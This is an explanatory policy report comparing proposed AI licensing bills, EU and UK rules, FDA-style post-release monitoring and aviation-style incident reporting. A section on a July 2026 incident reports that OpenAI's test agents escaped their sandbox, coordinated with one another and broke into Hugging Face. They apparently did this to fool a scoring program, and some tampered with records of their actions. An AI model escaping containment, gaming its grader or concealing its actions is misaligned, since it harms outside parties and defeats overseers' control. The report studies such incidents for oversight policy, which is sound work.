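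According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the strictest duties would apply to developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess its precautions. The government would license these organisations but not the models. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

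In this version, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons (such as biological weapons), committing serious harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The hospital assistant's wrong drug doses would not qualify, however many patients they harmed.

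If the Secretary made a preliminary finding of imminent risk, the Secretary could issue a temporary order restricting the model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

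The July version would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it harder to repeat the June action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though officials might still have cited a different reason.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's bill, also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a developer licence, but the company only has to pay a fee and file details of its business, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

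Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, so Hashim and colleagues count the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three.

### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. It would also require outside assessments, but the assessors could certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the assessors, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public.

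Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He does think the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

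Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after its experience in June. The FRONTIER Act also involves a judge, but only after the government has acted. Letting the government act first is better when a danger is moving fast, because a judge who must decide every technical question afresh may reasonably want more time, even though courts can issue emergency orders quickly. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

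In November, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause in AI development, but he also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would address a danger that arises before release, but someone would have to decide which models were "much stronger".

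| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | What stops a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government | Lack of approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | A judgement that release is unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed organisations that the developer hires | The Commerce Secretary, with a hearing and court review | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Revised by Trahan |
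| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified assessors | A federal court | A court order | Leaked; company promised revisions |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | The government | A decision to block risky training | Outline only |

Two other members of Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed a simpler emergency power in July when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

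Kennedy, who had asked Altman for ideas in 2023, planned a kill switch bill in September. Hawley had a separate safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on any of these. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but override state AI laws.

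Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports the kill switch. But any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to start again with Democrats in control.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has chosen a middle course. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), and reduce any serious risks.

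The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If these don't show whether the provider is obeying the law, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it through an API or to its source code. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

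But the provider doesn't need a licence and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office before releasing a model. The EU has a legal right of access, which UK AISI lacks, but not the routine veto in the MONITOR Act. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. Narayan told British MPs in July 2026, before those powers took effect, that he knew of no country that had used the law to obtain access before release. His remark is therefore weak evidence that a legal approach fails.

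In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, its ministers were defending voluntary testing but declining to rule out a law. Putting testing on a "statutory footing" could mean giving UK AISI a permanent legal existence, requiring companies to let it test their models, or forbidding a release until it had finished testing. Only the last would be an approval system, and the first would not guarantee UK AISI access to any models.

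A law would also have to define what the institute tests. eWeek points out that a requirement could cover the model alone, or an agent with tools, passwords and permission to act on a network. The July incidents, in which agents with internet access targeted real organisations, are a strong argument for including agents. But an agent can have many combinations of tools and permissions, so the institute would have much more to test.

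A duty to give access would help Britain with a reluctant company, but less with a reluctant American government. If Washington again asked companies to delay British testing, the companies might have to disobey one government or withhold their models from British customers. Ministers would have to decide whether access was worth that risk.

### Would a licence protect the largest companies?

Established companies can afford to obtain a licence more easily than new ones. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta had a stake in the argument because it was publishing models that anyone could download.

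Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to the largest companies. According to a statement released by Congressman Jay Obernolte, tying the FRONTIER Act to very large investments in AI would spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. Belfield makes a similar case for thresholds based on computing power, arguing that few companies can afford a frontier training run and that complying would cost a small fraction of what development costs.

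This answer works well for a small start-up, but less well for a company just large enough to challenge the leaders. If approval takes months, the leaders can keep selling their approved models while the challenger waits. Thresholds also need updating, because computing power gets cheaper and a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds for this reason.

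The companies' behaviour also suggests that they don't consistently see licensing as an advantage. Altman asked for licences in 2023 but opposed required approval in 2025. Anthropic's leaked draft would have made it hard for the government to block any company's model, including a competitor's. The companies may still want rules that suit them.

### What would happen to open models?

Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, anyone can download and change it. Nobody can recall all the copies, so an emergency order would do little after release. The argument for approval in advance is therefore strongest for these models.

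Approval would be hardest to obtain for developers of open models. The developer of a closed model can promise to monitor customers and improve its safeguards, but the developer of an open model can't stop users from removing safeguards. A regulator that took this seriously might refuse every open model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Researchers and small companies would then lose models that they can study and adapt without depending on a large supplier.

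Supporters can answer that most open models would fall below a licensing threshold set for the most advanced models. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he didn't want regulation to slow down open-source work. But the threshold only postpones the problem, because open models tend to gain the abilities of the best closed models later. An American licensing requirement also couldn't prevent a Chinese company from publishing a model, although it could discourage American companies from using that model. Refusing an open release would still be justified if a model had dangerous abilities, such as being able to help substantially with biological weapons, because the release could not be undone.

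### Approval by what standard?

A regulator that can refuse a model has to know how much risk is too much. The standard in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell thought this calculation very difficult for a general-purpose model. The standard could also favour the most popular models, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can point to very large benefits.

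Better measurements would help, but they would not settle the question. UK AISI has measured how much models help non-experts plan viral recovery. A regulator could set a limit on that help, but someone would still have to choose the limit and defend it.

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act don't want fixed rules. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for what happens in the real world.

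Competition could make the checks worse, however. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, commenting on Anthropic's draft, warned that assessors who need no licence would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by licensing the verifiers and having a government auditor report on their independence every year. But the developer still chooses and pays its verifier, so a strict verifier could lose business. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by using government evaluators, if the government can hire enough of them.

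Governments may find it difficult to license or approve models, because training people to judge a frontier model takes much longer than creating a regulator. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

### Two kinds of delay

Requiring approval could delay useful models, especially if the regulator has too few staff. Belfield expected only a few companies to do frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year, but releases now come more often than that. Since June 2026, Anthropic alone has released Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. If every release needed a full review, the regulator would soon have a backlog.

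Congress could limit reviews to new models and substantial changes, and give the regulator a deadline. But it would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. If the developer can go ahead, an overworked regulator will let models through without examining them, as the FDA could with new drugs before 1962. If the developer has to keep waiting, the regulator has less reason to hurry.

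The new office's staffing therefore matters as much as its powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the July bill for establishing its regulator in a single line among the definitions. That regulator would have had to write rules for developers' safety plans, license the verifiers and decide which changes to a model were substantial.

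The laws would also take time to work. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers could then have up to a year after it licensed the first suitable verifier, so their first required assessment might come 18 months or more after the bill became law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until the rest took effect, officials would have to learn of a danger in time without the evaluators the bill would provide.

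## What can be learned by monitoring models after release?

Drug regulators expect to keep learning about a medicine after they approve it. According to FDA (2024) guidance for the agency's safety reviewers, trials can't reveal every risk. Once a drug is on sale, it reaches many more patients, including people who have other illnesses or take other medicines. AI companies and their customers already record much of the information needed for similar post-market surveillance of AI models, but governments see very little of it.

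### How the FDA finds a problem

The FDA starts with reports of adverse events, meaning any medical problems that arise when someone uses a drug, whether or not the drug caused them. The law requires drug companies to report. Reporting is usually voluntary for patients and doctors, who can write to the FDA or to the company, which must pass on certain reports.

The FDA says it has been processing about six million reports a year on all the products it regulates. In March 2026 it began moving them from seven databases into one system. The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, nearly four times the budget of the American AI testing centre.

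Adverse event reports alone can't show how often a drug causes harm. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million reports on drugs and related products in the FDA's new monitoring system. But many problems go unreported, and the system has no reliable figures for how many people took each drug. A safe drug with millions of users may have more reports than a dangerous drug that few people take.

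To get around this, the FDA looks for problems that appear unusually often in the reports about one drug. The FDA's *Data Mining* describes comparing the observed number of reports with the expected number. Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 10,000 concern a particular drug and 5,000 mention liver failure. If the two were unrelated, about 50 reports would mention both (10,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If 150 do, reviewers have a signal, which is a reason to investigate but not proof that the drug caused the liver failure. They can set a lower threshold for a signal when the problem is serious or the drug is new.

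Reviewers then read the reports themselves. They check whether the problem began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient quit taking it, and came back when the patient resumed. They also consider whether another illness or medicine could explain it. For most new kinds of drug, staff generally screen incoming reports weekly for the first three years.

### Searching health records

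In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would search existing health records, so that the agency would not have to rely on people reporting problems. The result, Sentinel, mainly uses insurance claims. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports that 128.7 million people had records that were still growing in April 2024. The insurers and other organisations that hold the records convert them to a common format and answer the FDA's queries. The Sentinel Initiative says this arrangement protects patients' privacy.

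The FDA once came across a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker drug. A single case could have been a coincidence, so the agency used Sentinel to find out how many children were taking beta-blockers and how often they had the same problem. It combined the results with other evidence and approved new warnings for the whole class.

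Sentinel can also search for problems that nobody has suspected, but these searches have produced less so far. By the end of 2024, only two had turned up something the FDA chose to investigate, and it closed both cases at an early stage. The drugs may have had no serious undiscovered risks, but insurance claims also lack the clinical detail that some studies need.

If the FDA cannot answer a question using reports or Sentinel, it can require the company to carry out a further study. It can demand a new clinical trial only if such a study would not be enough. The review of drugs approved in 2008 showed that companies can be slow to finish the post-approval work they promise.

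When the evidence does point to a risk, the options listed in FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* include changes to the label, a plan to manage the risk, and suspension or withdrawal from the market. Monitoring can justify loosening rules as well as tightening them, as it did with alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome in women. The FDA approved it in 2000, and the manufacturer withdrew it soon afterwards amid reports of ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply. The drug returned in 2002 with a strong warning and a programme to manage its risks. The FDA later relaxed the restrictions, used Sentinel to check that the rate of colitis was no higher than the label stated, and then ended the programme.

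New safety problems often emerge in drugs even after full trials. Fricker, writing for the cancer news service ecancer, reports on a study of 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Within ten years of approval, 30.8% had a new safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a prominent boxed warning or a public safety announcement. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

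*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that problems appeared sooner in a different group of drugs. Of 52 cancer drugs approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020, 36 had later safety actions, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because the cancer study also counted less prominent warnings.

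### Who knows what about an AI model?

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the evidence about AI in use into three kinds. Integration data show which products and industries use a model, usage data show what people do with those products, and harm data record the effects, including failures and near misses.

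| Kind of data | Developer of the model | Firm that deploys it | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Its direct customers and how much they use the model, if it also hosts the model | Its own products and customers | Business surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's |
| Usage | Requests and answers that pass through its computers, within the limits of customers' privacy | Detailed records of what users do with the product | Little, unless companies share it |
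| Harm | Complaints, and misuse that it detects | Complaints and, in some settings, what happened to people afterwards | Public reports, and notifications under laws for particular sectors |

In the hospital example, the AI company could count the software firm's requests, but it would not know whether a letter had harmed a patient. The software firm could see how doctors edited the drafts. Only the hospital could compare a letter with the patient's later treatment, and it might not know that the AI company had changed the model. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to connect the three kinds of data.

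Software is much easier to monitor than medicine in one respect, because a computer can count every use. A hospital could therefore calculate how often problems occur, which the FDA can't do from its reports. Suppose the assistant writes 20,000 drafts a month and doctors correct the dose in 200 of them. After the model changes, they correct 300 a month. If the patients and doctors are much the same, chance would typically shift the figure by about 22, so an increase of 100 is strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

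The same scale helps reveal rare faults, since a test of a few thousand requests can miss a fault that appears many times a day on a popular service. But somebody has to recognise the failure, and doctors' corrections would not include the wrong doses they missed. If doctors grew used to the tool and checked less carefully, they would make fewer corrections while more errors reached patients. The hospital would have to check a random sample of letters against the full records to tell this apart from a real improvement.

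### What the companies publish

*AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that AI companies already monitor their models' behaviour and use. Some publish part of what they find. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), for example, OpenAI staff and academic economists used automated programs to classify messages, so that no researcher had to read them, and found that more than 70% were unrelated to work. The study covered consumer accounts but not business ones, so it would not include a hospital's letter-writing tool. It also didn't measure whether the answers helped or harmed anyone.

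In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts and developed a new way to detect similar activity. This is good evidence that monitoring can find serious misuse that testing before release did not prevent. But a company can report only the cases it notices, and it chooses which of those to publish. Because the number of missed cases is unknown, a rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

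### How could governments get the data?

Stein and colleagues suggest that the British and American testing bodies could ask for usage data under their voluntary agreements with developers. UK AISI planned early on to study how people use AI. Voluntary sharing is quick to set up, but the companies whose data would reveal the most problems may be the least willing to share it.

Governments could instead require AI companies by law to report how their models are used. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys, and Stein and colleagues see this as a useful example for AI. A government could begin by asking how much each industry uses a model, what people use it for, and how often it has access to tools such as a web browser. Companies may object that these figures would reveal commercial opportunities to competitors.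 Full confidentiality would address that objection, but in other industries it has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

*AI Model Registries* describes direct monitoring by governments as difficult at this stage, partly because there are no robust national standards for it. Officials could leave the monitoring to companies and require them to report the results. That would use systems the companies already have but give officials less oversight.

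The European Union has taken this second route. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The firm using the system has to monitor it too, and tell the provider about risks it finds. However, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

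- Stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among their uses.
- AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that national enforcement authorities received their powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice they can act only once member states have set them up. They must wait more than a year before they can enforce the monitoring duties. Even then, the duties might not cover the discharge assistant, since Mehri and colleagues concluded that the Dutch tool was not a medical device.

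The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, already in force, require developers of models that pose a systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The Act doesn't require these developers to publish regular figures on how people use their models. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice agree to monitor their models after release.

### Privacy and open models

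People type medical histories and family problems into AI products and expect the companies to keep them private. A government that collected every conversation could do more harm than many of the failures it was looking for. Stein and colleagues suggest studying conversations that users have agreed to donate, or analysing records in ways that conceal who wrote them. Another approach is Sentinel, which lets the FDA send a question to the organisations that hold the records. These methods work well for counting common problems but are less suitable for investigating one suspicious user, when somebody may need to read the conversation.

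Open-weight models are harder to monitor. A cloud company that runs one for its customers processes their requests and could supply some data. But people can run the model on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the government can see what they do. The people most determined to misuse a model have the strongest reason to do this, so monitoring only hosted models would miss some of the worst cases.

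### Did the model cause the harm?

Drug regulators sometimes struggle to identify which product a report is about. When several companies sell the same medicine, patients often report the best-known brand even if they took a cheaper version. Similarly, a patient who receives a faulty discharge letter may not know that AI wrote it, and would be very unlikely to know which model the hospital was using that day.

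A written error is in one respect easier to investigate than a drug reaction. The hospital or its supplier could run the same notes through the old and new models several times, since the answers vary, and see which one produces the wrong dose. This works only if the supplier has kept the notes and the prompt and can still use the old model. Such tests also can't show whether AI has weakened students' skills or put people out of work, since nobody can rerun those years without AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend sustained monitoring for slow-building effects like these, because there is still time to change course.

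How quickly problems emerge also matters, because companies now replace their leading models within months. If a problem took 4.2 years to emerge, most customers would already have stopped using the model. The finding would still be useful if newer models had the same fault, but somebody would have to check whether they did.

### When the first case is the disaster

Monitoring for harm reveals a danger only after somebody has been hurt. With a drug, the first injuries can lead to a warning that protects later patients, but if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the first recorded harm could be an epidemic.

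Monitoring usage can give an earlier warning if an attacker asks a hosted model many suspicious questions before acting on the answers. It won't help if the attacker runs a model on a private computer, so the case for testing before release is stronger for this kind of danger.

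## What would mandatory incident reporting and investigation add?

Monitoring shows how often an AI product fails across many uses, while incident investigators try to find out why a single failure happened so that other people can avoid it. A complete incident regime defines incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and sets a deadline for reporting them. It also protects the people who report, assigns investigations to someone independent of both the company and its regulator, and publishes the lessons. Commercial aviation has all of this, while the new AI laws have definitions and deadlines but little else.

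### Two systems in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

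The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, alerts the industry to urgent hazards and puts reports in a public database. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

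The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. The board can demand records and testimony. It lets the airline and the manufacturer send engineers to help, but not lawyers or insurers. It then publishes a probable cause and recommendations, which the FAA must answer but need not adopt.

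The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the FAA, so it can examine the regulator's mistakes. After the two 737 MAX crashes, it recommended that the FAA reconsider the assumptions about pilots' reactions that the agency accepted when certifying aircraft.

Near-miss reports are numerous and cost little, but they depend on people being willing to admit mistakes, so the law protects those who send them. Accident investigations are slow and expensive, and they can't depend on anyone's goodwill. It would be hard to make a single AI reporting rule work for both.

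### What the AI laws require

The European Union, California and New York have all adopted rules on AI incidents.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to the national authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Postponed with the other high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 |
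| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The frontier developer, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | In force since January 2026 |
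| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds firmer deadlines for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

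California's definition is narrow. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

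Only the last covers events that have not yet caused harm, and it excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophe, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the hospital example, the law would almost certainly not cover a wrong dose that killed one patient. The death could be reportable in Europe, but only if the assistant counted as a high-risk system.

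In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Company staff have some protection if they speak up, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents misbehaving might not be covered.

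None of these laws creates an independent investigator. The authorities that receive the reports can ask questions or take a company to court, but nobody is responsible for explaining a failure to the rest of the industry.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, and had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

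The agents got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break in the way the instructions required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the scoring program instead, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

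Hugging Face found that the intruders had gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
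| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents in a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone or something has taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and shut the system down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
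| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts another investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It also accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

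### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice as gaps in the data became clear. They spoke with nine researchers at some length and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them computing credits, and they used roughly $400,000 worth.

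OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the warnings in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

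OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the broad terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One passage it cut was about how the main research model was trained and used. The investigators could not query this model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The AI agents that helped them read the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

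The result is good evidence of what the agents did and fairly good evidence of why, but it reveals very little about the people involved. An accident investigator would want to know why staff let a test continue on 27 June, and who decided on 7 July that it was safe to start again. OpenAI has answered some of this in its own report. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the report's main findings, but METR and Redwood's investigation did not include checking that report.

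Shortly after the break-in, The Decoder reported that METR wanted a broader approach, in which AI companies would keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators already working inside a company could start sooner, because they would know its systems and have arranged access in advance. Both proposals would improve on what happened in July, but a company could still refuse or set narrow terms unless a law gave the investigator a right of entry.

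### Did anyone have to report it?

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the law's exception for safety evaluations. That exception covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this test was designed to measure hacking. The rest of the definition seems to matter more. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is a closer fit, since agents tampered with records of their own actions. However, Wijk and colleagues found that in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to trick an automated scorer rather than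 people. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the tampering materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's law had not taken effect. It is less clear whether the EU's duties applied, because they concern models that a company has put on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but the research model was not. OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, which may have included the AI Office.

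Even a reportable incident might not have become public. Under SB 53, reports go to the state, which will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. KQED contrasts this with California's rule that hacked companies must disclose data breaches. A hacked company could therefore have to tell the public about a break-in even if the company whose agents carried it out does not.

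Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, still defended the law as strong in July. By September he was calling the gap in the law a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, had asked the state to strengthen it.

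### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about how carefully it monitored such tests.

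OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to passages of the complaint quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the company responded to subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

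Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had been open about the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

These are allegations, and "lost control" could cover anything from a serious attack to an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page. The two sides also differ over how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, its own alert and investigation came first, and Hugging Face then confirmed the connection. A court may eventually settle such points, but its job will be to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, not to explain to Google or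 Anthropic how to avoid the same failure.

### Britain and the voluntary databases

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for a reporting regime in *AI incident reporting* (2024). Regulators such as the MHRA already collect incident reports in their own sectors, but the centre worried about incidents that belong to no sector. Its examples included misaligned agents, misuse of a model in weapons development, and dangerous advice from AI companions. It also pointed to the government's own use of AI, which could wrongly cut off someone's benefits.

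The centre expected three benefits. Ministers would learn how AI was failing and could adjust regulation. They could coordinate a quick response to a major incident and then investigate its causes. Small failures would also give early warning of larger ones. The centre recommended starting with incidents in public services, asking regulators where the worst gaps were, and building a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Britain could start most of this without a new law, so a lack of legal powers doesn't explain why it hasn't.

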